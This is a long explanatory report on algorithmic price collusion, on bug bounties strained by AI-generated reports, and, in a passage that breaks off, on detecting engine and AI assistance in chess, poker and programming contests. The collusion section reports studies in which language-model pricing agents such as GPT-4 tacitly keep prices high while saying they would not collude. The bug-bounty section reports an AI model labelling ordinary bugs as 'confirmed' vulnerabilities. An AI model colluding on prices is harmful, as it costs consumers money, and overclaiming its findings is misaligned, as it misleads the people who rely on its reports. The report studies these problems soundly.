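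High profits alone do not prove collusion, because a program might have failed to learn that undercutting its rival is profitable. To check, the researchers forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by lowering its own price from 1.78 to about 1.54, however large the original cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the total profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4% on average, and was unprofitable in over 95% of cases.

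When the researchers set the programs to give much less weight to future profits (δ = 0.35), the gain fell to 16%. About 12 percentage points of that could come from the coarse list of prices. Since the programs priced almost competitively when retaliation was no deterrent, their high prices elsewhere look like genuine collusion.

### The objection that learning takes too long

With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or eight years if prices change every five minutes. A real market would change many times in that period, and a rival could take advantage of a program that was still experimenting.

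Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms can train software in simulation before using it. But training against one rival transfers poorly to another. When they paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but that could still take several months if each period lasts five minutes. The experiment shows that simple programs can learn to collude, but it is weak evidence about how often they do so in shops.

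German petrol stations, which gained wide access to pricing software in 2017, provide some evidence from a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices, such as more frequent adjustments. Profit margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with just two stations, margins rose only if both adopted the software, and the increase began about a year later.

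This pattern fits collusion better than the main alternative explanation, that the software predicts demand well. Better predictions should also help a station with no competitors, or one whose rival still sets prices by hand. The delay suggests that the programs, or the people configuring them, had to learn. But the researchers did not have the code, so they could not check whether it punished price cuts as Calvano's programs did.

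### Language models can start straight away

A language model can set prices without years of training in a particular market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for both firms in Calvano's market. In each of 300 periods, each copy of the model received up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, along with the notes it had written in the previous period, and then set a new price. The two copies could not communicate, and neither was told that its competitor was a computer.

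The researchers tried two sets of instructions, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that the model should not take actions that "undermine profitability", and the second added that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first brought profits close to a monopolist's. With the second, the average profit was 28.6, which on Calvano's measure is about 55% of the way from competitive to monopoly profit. Knowledge doesn't seem to explain the difference, because models given either set answered every time, when asked, that undercutting would increase sales.

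To find out why the models kept prices high, the researchers went back to early periods of finished runs and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the next price by 0.039 on average, while sentences recommending undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The written reasoning therefore affects the price, and reasoning about avoiding price wars partly explains the high prices. The effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between competitive and monopoly prices, although the test measured only one period.

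These results make it hard to regulate such systems through their instructions. Fish and colleagues told the models to value immediate profit more, since a firm that cares little about the future has little to fear from retaliation. The average price barely changed (1.685 instead of 1.689), and the models mentioned price wars more often. Regulators can't rely on a model's assurances either. When asked, ChatGPT replied that it would not help a seller collude.

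In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the highest prices. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit 27.2, a gain of about 43%. The newer model still kept prices well above the competitive level but earned less from it than GPT-4 had. A follow-up by the same group found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models.

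Models can also avoid competing by dividing up a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), they chose quantities of several products to supply rather than prices, and came to specialise in different products. All these markets are much simpler than real ones, with a few sellers and stable demand.

### Why the auction format matters

A rule-maker who runs the market can change the conditions in which programs learn. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning programs bid repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each. The programs could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In theory, competition should push both bids to 0.95, whether the winner pays its own bid (first-price) or the other bid (second-price).

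After a million auctions, average revenue was 0.95 under the second-price rule but only 0.24 under the first-price rule. The bidding programs did not remember past bids, so they could not punish each other for them. The difference in revenue came from what a program learns when it wins.

Suppose both programs are bidding 0.20 and one tries 0.50. Under the second-price rule, it wins and pays 0.20. It would have paid the same with any other winning bid, so it has no reason to lower its bid, and the loser has to bid higher to win again. Under the first-price rule, the winner pays 0.50 and soon learns that 0.25 wins just as often for less. By the time the loser matches the winner's bid, that bid is likely to be low.

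Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations. Truthful bidding is the best strategy in a second-price auction whatever rivals bid, but programs also learned to bid competitively under a payment rule that was close to second-price and had no such strategy. Programs that started with low bids in the second-price auction also came to bid competitively. But when the researchers added an artificial pull towards low bids, bidding in that auction became collusive too.

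Telling bidders after each first-price auction the lowest bid that would have won restored competition. Google began doing this in 2019 when it switched its display-advertising auctions from second-price to first-price. Suppose the bidding programs have moved from 0.30 to 0.40. Without the extra information, each still has the high estimate of the profit from bidding 0.30 that it formed when both bid that amount, so they eventually drift back. With the information, each can work out after every auction that 0.30 would have lost to its rival's 0.40 and earned nothing, so its estimate falls and it stops returning to the lower bid.

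This remedy depends on how the bidders learn. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) notes that the original result comes from particular versions of Q-learning in which both bidders are alike. Its tests of other common learning methods found no systematic departure from competitive bidding.

Language models, by contrast, may collude even when they know the lowest winning bid. Fish and colleagues ran a first-price auction in which GPT-4 bidders always learned that bid. Each bidder's profit still averaged 11.5% of the item's value when the instructions stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, compared with 0.6% when they stressed that higher bids win more often. Disclosure is easy and worth trying, but an auctioneer can't assume that it will work on every kind of bidder.

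More information can help programs collude if they remember their rivals' moves and punish them. Calvano's programs colluded because each could see the other's last price. An auctioneer deciding what to publish therefore needs to know whether bidders are more likely to use the information to correct their estimates or to retaliate against each other.

### Two routes to collusion in trading

Programs get far more practice in financial markets than in shops, because financial prices can change many times a second. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators who all have useful information about an asset. A speculator who trades heavily on it moves the price and leaves less profit for the others, so they earn more as a group if each trades cautiously. Q-learning programs learned to trade cautiously in two ways.

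When others do little random trading, a sudden price movement shows that one of the speculators has traded too heavily. The programs learn to respond by trading heavily themselves for a while, which makes the first speculator's heavy trading unprofitable. This response is much like the price wars in Calvano's market.

When there is a lot of random trading, price movements are too noisy for that. The programs still trade cautiously because of a bias in how they learn. When a large trade loses money through bad luck, the program lowers its estimate of the profit from large trades and stops making them, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. By contrast, the program repeats a lucky large trade and soon corrects its overestimate. If all the programs share this bias, they all become too cautious and all profit from it.

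An exchange that hides information to prevent retaliation could therefore leave the programs colluding through error instead. Collusion through error involves no threat, so a regulator who looks only for punishment would miss it. It may be less durable, though, because a firm with a better learning method would find that larger trades are profitable and would have an incentive to make them.

### Laws on shared pricing software

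The main American case is against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to many competing landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, alleging that the software let landlords share confidential information and align their rents. The case fits existing law because competitors can also make an illegal agreement through a go-between, in what lawyers call a hub-and-spoke arrangement.

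The US Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage in November 2025. It would bar RealPage from using competing landlords' private data when it recommends a rent, and would let it train its models only on private data that is at least 12 months old. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign features that limited rent reductions, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

California's *AB 325* is broader and applies to all industries. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability* quotes the law's definition of a "common pricing algorithm", which covers any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing anyone to adopt its recommendations. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, since a complaint no longer has to include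 facts that tend to rule out independent action.

How much AB 325 adds to existing law is disputed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 325* (2025), describes the ban on price-fixing by algorithm as a clarification of existing law. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* argues that the law may not cover much that was legal before, since a violation still requires conspiracy or coercion. Making lawsuits easier to start may matter more in practice, because plaintiffs can rarely see how a pricing program works until a court orders the company to disclose it.

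New York's law covers only housing but goes further there. It targets software that combines data from several landlords and recommends rents or other lease terms, and the state doesn't need to prove a separate agreement between the landlords. Multifamily Dive reports that New York was the first state to impose such a ban. New Jersey followed in 2026 with its FAIR Act, which targets shared rental data and pricing software, according to WHYY's *New Jersey takes aim at rent-setting algorithms used by landlords*.

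RealPage sued New York over its rent software law, arguing that the company's recommendations are speech protected by the First Amendment. The state replied that it was regulating anticompetitive conduct, according to MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026). By the end of September 2026, a federal judge had temporarily blocked part of the law. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that the judge found the company only "marginally" likely to win on free speech. The state asked the judge to reconsider, and RealPage opposed the request in October.

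| | What it catches | What it misses | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealPage settlement | One company's use of landlords' current private data | Other companies, and recommendations based on public data | Proposed in November 2025 |
| California's AB 325 | Conspiracy through shared software, and pressure to follow its prices | Shared software without conspiracy or coercion | In force since 1 January 2026 |
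| New York's rent law | Shared rent-setting software, without proof of a separate agreement | Other industries, and programs that use only one landlord's data | In force since December 2025, but partly blocked |

None of these measures would clearly apply to the programs in Calvano's experiment, which belonged to separate firms and shared only public prices. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* confirms that California's law does not restrict a company's own pricing tools. The law is harder to apply to language models. Two shops that give their competitors' prices to the same model might well be using a common pricing algorithm, but they would not be breaking the law without a conspiracy or coercion.

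### Auditing prices instead of agreements

Hartline and colleagues propose judging a pricing program by its record, without inspecting its code or asking what anyone intended. Their audit calculates the seller's "calibrated regret", which is how much more it could have earned by consistently replacing one of its prices with another if its rivals' prices had stayed the same.

In Calvano's market, when two sellers both charge 1.92, each earns 33.8 per period but could have earned 41.0 by charging 1.65. The difference of 7.2 is the seller's regret, and it would fail a strict audit. When both charge 1.47, neither could have earned more at another price, so each has zero regret and would pass.

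The calculation holds rivals' prices fixed, so a seller can't excuse high prices by saying that a cut would have started a price war. This is a strength of the test, because fear of retaliation sustains most tacit collusion. The test can catch separate programs that have never communicated.

The audit has to examine each price the seller used. Under a weaker test, a seller would pass if no single fixed price would have earned more over the whole period, which is the no-regret property of the bidding programs discussed earlier. Hartline and colleagues show that one seller can manipulate a rival's no-regret program into charging high prices, so that both sellers profit and both pass the weaker test.

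An auditor also needs to estimate what would have happened at prices the seller did not charge. The original version of the audit, in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), required sellers to use every possible price some of the time. The newer version lets a seller avoid some prices, such as 3.00 if it always charges 2.99 instead. Where data are missing, the auditor assumes the highest regret consistent with the rest of the record. This lets more honest sellers pass without making collusion easier to hide.

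The audit's main weakness is that it depends on the seller's costs, which a regulator may not know. A high price looks competitive if costs are high. In Calvano's market, where the true cost is 1, a seller charging the monopoly price of 1.92 would pass if the regulator accepted a cost of about 1.53. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with Q-learning programs. The audit detected their high prices when it allowed only a narrow range of costs, but not when the range was wide. Regulators would have to investigate what costs are reasonable in each industry, so the audit would need more than pricing data.

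The test would also fail some sellers whose software is merely bad at setting prices. Hartline and colleagues answer that these sellers can switch to programs that pass. That is reasonable to ask of an airline or a large online retailer, but switching is harder for a small shop that buys its software from someone else.

The audit is still a research proposal. Calvano and colleagues suggest another approach, in which authorities obtain a suspect program and test it in a simulation of its industry. The test would show directly whether the program punishes rivals' price cuts. Investigators can't test a human manager this way. To test a language model, they would also need the seller's exact instructions and the model's saved notes, because a sentence or two can change the prices it sets.

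## How can a bug bounty work when reports cost almost nothing to produce?

Bug bounties depend on the assumption that reports take effort to write. Reports normally stay private until developers have fixed the flaw, and somebody first has to check whether each one is real and serious, which security teams call triage. Writing a convincing report used to take hours, which kept most bad ones away, but an AI model can write one in a minute.

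### What a report costs each side

Suppose a bounty pays $1,000 for a real flaw, and a reporter has a guess with a 2% chance of being right. On average the guess is worth 2% × $1,000 = $20. If the report takes $200 worth of effort, the reporter won't bother. If it takes a $1 prompt, the reporter gains $19 on average by sending it, and can send a hundred more. In general, with a reward R, a chance p of being right and a cost c, reporting pays when

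pR > c

Triage costs don't appear in that formula because the reporter doesn't pay them. If triage costs $100 a report and one report in 50 is real, the programme spends 50 × $100 = $5,000 to find each real flaw, before paying the reward.

A deposit would make the reporter bear some of this cost. Suppose each reporter pays D, and the programme refunds it if the report is valid. Reporting then pays when

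pR − (1 − p)D > c

The guesser with the $1 prompt breaks even when D = ($20 − $1) / 0.98, or about $19. With any larger deposit, guessing loses money on average. The table shows the expected gain for four reporters.

| Reporter | Chance of being right, as the reporter sees it | Cost of the report | Expected gain, no deposit | Expected gain, $20 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser working by hand | 2% | $200 | −$180 | −$199.60 |
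| Guesser with a prompt | 2% | $1 | $19 | −$0.60 |
| Expert | 80% | $200 | $600 | $596 |
| Overconfident guesser with a prompt | 50% | $1 | $499 | $489 |

The deposit stops the guesser who uses a prompt and costs the expert $4 on average. It doesn't stop the overconfident guesser, because people decide based on their own estimate of their chances. A programme that pays more needs a larger deposit. With a $10,000 reward, stopping a guesser with the same 2% chance of success would take a deposit of about $203.

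### How curl's bounty ended

Curl is a free, open-source tool for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and most online services. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, started a bug bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform for receiving vulnerability reports. By January 2026 the bounty had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each, close to the reward in the example.

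In earlier years, more than 15% of the reports sent to curl were real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Early that year, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] May 9, 2025*, curl received 32 reports, of which two were genuine and six were "AI slop", plausible text from a model that nobody had properly checked. Some of the others may have been slop too. He thought the underlying problem was that reports take little effort to submit but a lot to dismiss.

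Stenberg (2025) writes in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Only one report in 20 described a real vulnerability, so the team spent between 30 and 240 hours for each real vulnerability it found. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it.

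The curl project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the problem, but rewards alone can't explain the increase in reports. According to HackerOne's figures, reports to curl had risen sharply over the previous year, while reports to other open-source programmes that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node.js and Rails, had stayed flat or declined slightly. Stenberg said the reason for the difference was still a matter for speculation.

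The curl team also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts curl's code, and soon regretted it. GitHub emailed the full text of confidential reports, gave the team no way to comment without the reporter seeing, and offered no way to publish a rejected report marked as invalid. The team returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without offering rewards.

### Good reports, but too many

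After the return, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. Almost every report showed signs of AI help, but most were now detailed and of high quality. The share of reports that were confirmed was back to about 15 or 16%, according to a summary of the same post.

Reports kept increasing, and by late May curl was getting more than one a day, about twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. At 2025 triage times, assessing seven reports a week would take 10 to 84 hours of work. For each real vulnerability, the team also has to write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code and publish an advisory. Stenberg, who was already working more than 50 hours a week, wrote that he might soon have to cut his hours.

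In July 2026 the team accepted no vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026) says one person emailed a report anyway and he ignored it. No emergency came up, and he called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. But the break may mostly have postponed the work, since the September release fixed nine vulnerabilities and the October release fixed 22.

In late May Stenberg expected curl to have published 30 vulnerabilities for the year by the end of June. The September and October releases brought the total to just over 60, compared with 87 in almost seven years of the bounty. Most of the new ones are minor. Finding them is good for curl's users, but in 2026 the maintainers are getting more real reports than they can comfortably handle. The bounty ended because of a different problem, which was that most reports in 2025 were worthless. Anything that deterred guessers would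 have helped with that, but a deposit would do little about real reports because the project would have to refund it.

### The same problems at other programmes

The Internet Bug Bounty, which used pooled donations to pay rewards for flaws found in curl, Node.js and other open-source projects, paused in spring 2026. HackerOne, which ran it, blamed a shortage of people to fix flaws, saying that "the balance between findings and remediation capacity in open source has substantively shifted" in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

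Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, had both problems. Over the 2025–26 holidays its volunteers received more than 30 reports in a month, more than they could handle, and many were of low quality. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) announced that reporters would need a score of at least 1.0 on Signal, HackerOne's measure of the quality of a person's past reports. The project then lost its rewards when the Internet Bug Bounty paused. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that it had no budget of its own to replace them. Node.js still accepts reports but no longer pays for them, which puts it close to curl's position, though not by choice.

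The OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports Node.js, found that most of these reports described bugs that were worth fixing but didn't count as vulnerabilities, because they involved no attack the project promises to resist. Many reports were nearly identical, which suggested that people were running similar AI tools on the same code.

Google's case looks more like curl's in 2025. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products, which include the Go programming language. It blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The programme still takes reports about its supply chain (the systems that build and distribute the code), and Google has promised an update in early 2027.

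Google may also have more real flaws than it can fix. GrapheneOS, which makes a security-focused version of Android, says that vulnerabilities found by AI inside and outside Google have "completely overwhelmed" the company (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). But GrapheneOS is not part of Google, and Google gave only the invalid reports as its reason for the freeze.

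### Does ending rewards work?

Curl's reports fell in February, after it stopped paying for them, and the slop had gone by April, but ending rewards may not be the main reason. The project changed its platform when it stopped paying, and AI models were also improving. In an informal poll, maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, git and more than 20 other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same rise in quality, so better models probably explain more of it than anything curl did.

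Google's freeze is some evidence that money still attracts speculative reports. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) notes that the programme paid between $100 and $31,337. The programme was still receiving mostly invalid automated reports half a year after the slop sent to curl had disappeared. A one-in-10,000 chance of the top reward is worth about $3, which is more than a $1 prompt costs. But the two programmes differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the question.

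Curl hasn't visibly lost skilled researchers since it stopped paying for reports, although the usual argument for bounties is that researchers may stop looking without them. By mid-March nobody had complained about the missing reward since curl returned to HackerOne, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*, and the roughly 60 vulnerabilities published in 2026 suggest that many people will look for flaws without a bounty. Curl is unusually famous, though, and finding a flaw in an obscure library would bring less attention.

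Recognition can also encourage weak reports. A confirmed flaw gets an entry in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Curl refused an entry for a bug that needed a web address beginning with a dot, which the internet's naming system doesn't allow. In February 2026 a reporter appealed the refusal to MITRE, which handles disputes over the catalogue. Stenberg had to explain the decision three times before MITRE agreed with him in June. The possibility of appeal also means that curl can't ignore its least serious vulnerabilities, because someone else could list them.

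### Deposits and reputation

Stenberg accepts that a refundable fee would probably reduce submissions a lot, but in 2025 he called it a rather hostile way to run an open project and noted that neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting the money. In 2026 he added that international payments are complicated, that refunds and disputed charges make more work, and that a fee would turn away some people with genuine findings. He did not rule out curl needing one later.

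These are good reasons for a small volunteer project, but weaker ones for a large company that already pays researchers around the world. Disputes would be a problem for both. HackerOne lowers a reporter's reputation score when a project closes a report as "not applicable", and Stenberg (2024) found in *curl bug-bounty stats* that reporters sometimes argued for a label that carried no penalty. They would have more reason to argue over a deposit, particularly when they had reported a real bug that the team didn't count as a vulnerability. A programme that keeps forfeited deposits profits from rejecting reports, so it would do better to give the money to charity.

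A deposit also makes little sense without a reward. If R is zero, an expert who is right 80% of the time loses $4 on average per report and gets only credit in return. Curl would therefore have to bring back its bounty before a deposit could work as it does in the formula.

Reputation scores avoid handling money, but they work only if new accounts are hard to get. Stenberg pointed out that a newcomer with a bad score can open another account the following week, so neither a lower score nor a ban deters them. The original Node.js threshold had the same weakness, because it let newcomers without a score send a limited number of reports. Node.js ended that allowance on 19 February 2026, and newcomers now have to contact the security team through a chat service first.

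The Node.js threshold makes throwaway accounts much less useful, but it also makes it harder for people to report a first discovery. At curl, most reports come from people who have never reported to the project before. Node.js hasn't published figures on how many reports, good or bad, its threshold has blocked.

### Proof that a machine can check

A programme can instead require evidence that software can test before a person reads the report, such as a reproducer, a short script that triggers the flaw. In the earlier example, if running each reproducer costs $1 and only the one for the real flaw works, the programme spends $150 instead of $5,000: $50 to run all 50 scripts and $100 to review the one report that passes. Reporters whose scripts work pay nothing extra, and newcomers compete on equal terms with experts.

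Good proof can save maintainers a lot of time when they check a report. In September 2026 Luna Tong of Anthropic, using the company's scanner, reported one of curl's most serious vulnerabilities in years, a flaw that could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The report included a complete environment for reproducing the attack, and the curl team confirmed the flaw within hours. Stenberg asks all reporters for a reproducer because the team otherwise has to make one itself.

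Google moved in the same direction in March 2026, when it began requiring stronger proof, "like OSS-Fuzz reproduction or a merged patch", for some tiers of its open-source programme (quoted in CSO Online, 2026). OSS-Fuzz is Google's service for feeding open-source programs unusual inputs until they fail. CSO Online describes the change as a ban on AI-generated reports, but the passage it quotes only requires better proof. The requirement didn't prevent the October freeze, but it covered only some tiers, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if every report needed proof.

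The larger limitation is that a reproducer doesn't show whether the behavior matters. Google had already seen reports of real coding mistakes in parts of a program that never run. Stenberg describes AI models finding bizarre combinations of curl's options that do something unexpected but would never be used by a real application. Even when a script demonstrates the behavior, a person still has to decide whether it is a vulnerability.

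Requiring proof works best where a demonstration answers most of what a reviewer needs to know. At Google's kernelCTF, a stolen flag shows that the attack worked, though paying only for the first one led to the speed race described earlier. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that Google has also changed its Android and Chrome bounties to favour concrete proof and working exploits, because AI has made it much easier to explain a flaw's cause and suggest a fix. Google cut some Chrome payments, then reversed part of the cuts. On 13 October 2026, less than two weeks after the freeze, *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Google was quadrupling its base rewards for memory-safety flaws in Chrome, with a focus on complex ones. Google evidently still thinks it is worth paying outsiders to find difficult flaws.

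### Using AI for triage

AI could perhaps check reports as well as write them, but curl's results suggest that it would struggle to judge whether a finding is a security vulnerability, which is the part that takes the most judgement. In May 2026 someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model used it to scan curl's code and sent the project five findings that the model had labelled "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and the last was an ordinary bug.

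Reports from outsiders using AI show the same weakness. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, curl received seven reports in one week of April and confirmed one. Reporters used AI for most reports that spring. The quality was high, but the reports tended to describe what the team considered "just bugs" or unclear documentation. So the AI tools were good at finding mistakes but poor at judging which ones endangered users. A triage program built on similar models would probably overrate many of the same bugs. It could still do the more mechanical work of running reproducers, spotting duplicates and checking claims against the documentation. But if its verdict decided who got paid, reporters would soon test which wording it accepts.

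Maintainers seem to get more use out of AI by searching their own code with it before outsiders do. Over eight to ten months, tools including AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. The maintainers could work through those findings without arguing over rewards, but outsiders were still sending more than one report a day afterwards.

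### Paying for fixes

When too few people are available to fix flaws, paying only for reports makes the shortage worse. Google is sending researchers shut out by its freeze to its other bounties or to its Patch Rewards programme, which pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. Stenberg asks reporters to include a patch, even if it is only 80% of a fix. Google is also automating fixes. Its *From finding to fixing* describes connecting OSS-Fuzz to CodeMender, an AI agent that looks for the cause of a flaw and writes a patch.

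Patches are cheap to generate too, so the original formula applies to them. If a merged patch earns $1,000, a $1 patch with a 2% chance of acceptance is worth sending, and somebody has to review about 50 patches for each one merged. Those reviews need care because a fix can be incomplete. Two of the nine vulnerabilities that Node.js fixed in March 2026 existed because earlier fixes had been incomplete. Whenever curl announces a fix, researchers immediately use AI to look for anything the fix missed. Automated tests can reject patches that break existing features or fail to stop the reproducer, but they can't establish that a fix is complete.

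Paying maintainers addresses the shortage more directly, if anyone is willing to do it. Stenberg has asked companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts, which would let the project pay more developers. During the July pause, paying customers could still report vulnerabilities and get help, but this didn't lead any worried companies to sign up.

### Handling minor flaws in public

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in its public issue tracker, and it keeps only the more serious ones confidential. In recent years the team could quickly tell that over 90% of submissions fell below the "high" level. A public tracker lets outsiders help assess and fix vulnerabilities, and lets reporters see what others have already found.

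There is less reason to keep bug reports secret when many people can find the same flaw with the same tools. The Node.js security lead made this argument in February 2026 and proposed handling reports in public, with a confidential process for rare exceptions. The OpenJS Foundation describes most of the reported bugs as "effectively public already" because anyone with a capable language model could find them.

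Stenberg acknowledges that each report takes as much work as before and that attackers get slightly longer to use a flaw before users receive the fix. That extra time seems acceptable for bugs that almost nobody could exploit, but it would have been too risky for the flaw Tong reported, which the team kept secret until the October release was ready.

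## Should contests for people ban, separate or admit machines?

Organisers of chess, poker, programming and hacking contests have tried four responses to machines: banning them and looking for cheats, giving them a separate division, admitting them openly, and abolishing the ranking. The right choice depends on whether a contest is meant to measure people, entertain them or get a problem solved. Chess organisers need to know who chose the moves, because a free program on a phone can now beat the world champion. Curl's maintainers can accept a report of a real flaw without knowing whether a person or a program found it.

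### How statisticians detect engine use in chess

The International Chess Federation (FIDE) has approved one method of judging from the moves alone whether a player had help from a chess engine, a program that calculates the best moves. In *Arbiters Corner April 2025*, the method's inventor, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan (2025), compares it to tossing coins.

A player rated about 2100, a strong club level, chooses the same move as the engine Stockfish about half the time. The number of matches in 100 moves therefore behaves like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. A player with 65 matches is (65 − 50) / 5 = 3 standard deviations above the average (a z-score of 3), which about one honest player in 750 would reach by luck. If the player keeps up that rate for 300 moves, the z-score rises to (195 − 150) / 8.7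 = 5.2, so a long record is much better evidence than a few games.

Some moves are obvious to everyone, such as recapturing a queen. Regan first runs a quick screening test based on broad averages. A full test, which takes hours per game, then estimates how likely a player of that rating is to choose each move in each position. In simplified form, if pᵢ is the chance that an honest player finds the engine's choice on move i, and m is the number of matches,

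z = (m − Σpᵢ) / √(Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

Matching the engine on an obvious move that a player would find with probability 0.95 adds only 0.05 to the difference between actual and expected matches, while matching it on a move that one player in ten would find adds 0.9. Regan says the full test most often shows that the player had easier positions than usual.

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) combine three such tests into one z-score. If the score is above 4.25 online or 5.00 in person, FIDE presumes the player cheated, and the player has to prove otherwise in disciplinary proceedings. A score of 2.50 or more can support other evidence.

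### How many flagged players are honest?

These thresholds are so high because honest players vastly outnumber cheats. Suppose 100,000 people play online, 1% of them cheat, and a test wrongly flags one honest player in 1,000. The test will flag 99 of the 99,000 honest players. If it also catches all 1,000 cheats, 9% of the people it flags are innocent. If it catches only one cheat in five, a third of the people it flags are innocent.

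Regan thinks about one player in 10,000 cheats in person, and between 1% and 2% online. The table uses 1% for online play.

| Setting and threshold | Honest players flagged per 100,000 players | Innocent share of flags if the test catches every cheat | Innocent share if it catches one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, one false alarm in 1,000 | 99 | 9% | 33% |
| Online, z above 4.25 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
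| In person, one false alarm in 1,000 | 100 | 91% | 98% |
| In person, z above 5.00 | 0.03 | 0.3% | 1.4% |

The same one-in-1,000 test is correct for nine in ten of the players it flags online but wrong for nine in ten of those it flags in person.

High thresholds also let careful cheats through. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) simulated a player who asks an engine for help only in the most complicated positions. Over matches of up to 60 games, the move-quality test almost always caught the player when the engine helped with a third of the moves, but rarely when it helped with only a handful per game, and a strong player may need only one or two hints to win.

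Results at Chess.com, the largest chess site, are consistent with this. *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday* covers a year of the site's weekly event for titled players. Chess.com later closed the accounts of about 24 (3.6%) of the 674 players who had at some point done better than its model predicted, and about 26 (0.7%) of the 3,666 who never had. So roughly half of the cheats it caught had never beaten the model's predictions.

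Chess.com therefore made monitoring software compulsory in prize events in September 2025, and its *Fair Play Update* (2025) reports significantly fewer cases of cheating in those events since then. Some cheats may just be hiding better, but monitoring a player's computer must make cheating harder. Cheating continues elsewhere on the site, and Chess.com closed 152,000 accounts in January 2026, or 0.52% of active users, according to the *Fair Play Update* (2026).

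False accusations also do damage, and FIDE's rules allow it to punish people who make them without reasonable grounds. According to ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission issues a decision* (2026), the commission banned the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik in July 2026 over public statements about David Navara, the late Daniel Naroditsky and other players. The ban was for two years, with the second year suspended, and Kramnik could appeal.

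### Bots and solvers in online poker

Large online poker sites ban bots, which play by themselves. Players may study between sessions with solvers, which calculate a strategy that is close to unbeatable, but may not consult them during a hand. Players call this banned use real-time assistance. PokerStars, for example, allows basic charts of starting hands but no tool that recommends an action in the current hand.

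To enforce these rules, sites scan for forbidden programs, look for inhuman timing and mouse movements, and compare an account's decisions with a solver's. They can also ask a suspect to film a session. A scan can't detect a second computer on the same desk, so a careful user of real-time assistance leaves little evidence except the decisions themselves.

Those decisions are harder to judge than chess moves because good poker players deliberately vary their play. Suppose a solver calls 30% of the time in one situation and strong human players call 40%. An account that copies the solver needs about 430 such decisions before its record is 4.25 standard deviations from the human average. Investigators can pool decisions from many situations, but they still need a long record, and the cheat keeps winning money in the meantime.

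Sites therefore also try to undo the harm that cheating causes. In 2020 GGPoker confiscated almost $1.2 million from accounts it had banned over real-time assistance. Refunding opponents works better in poker than in most contests because the site's records show who lost money to whom. In a chess tournament, by contrast, a player who lost to a cheat in round three can't replay the remaining rounds.

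### AtCoder keeps moving the line

AtCoder, a Japanese site that runs programming contests, tightened its limits on generative AI in its beginner and regular contests in 2024. According to its *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC Due to Technological Advancement* (2024), it left its hardest series, the AtCoder Grand Contest, open to AI because it planned to set only problems for it that AI could not solve.

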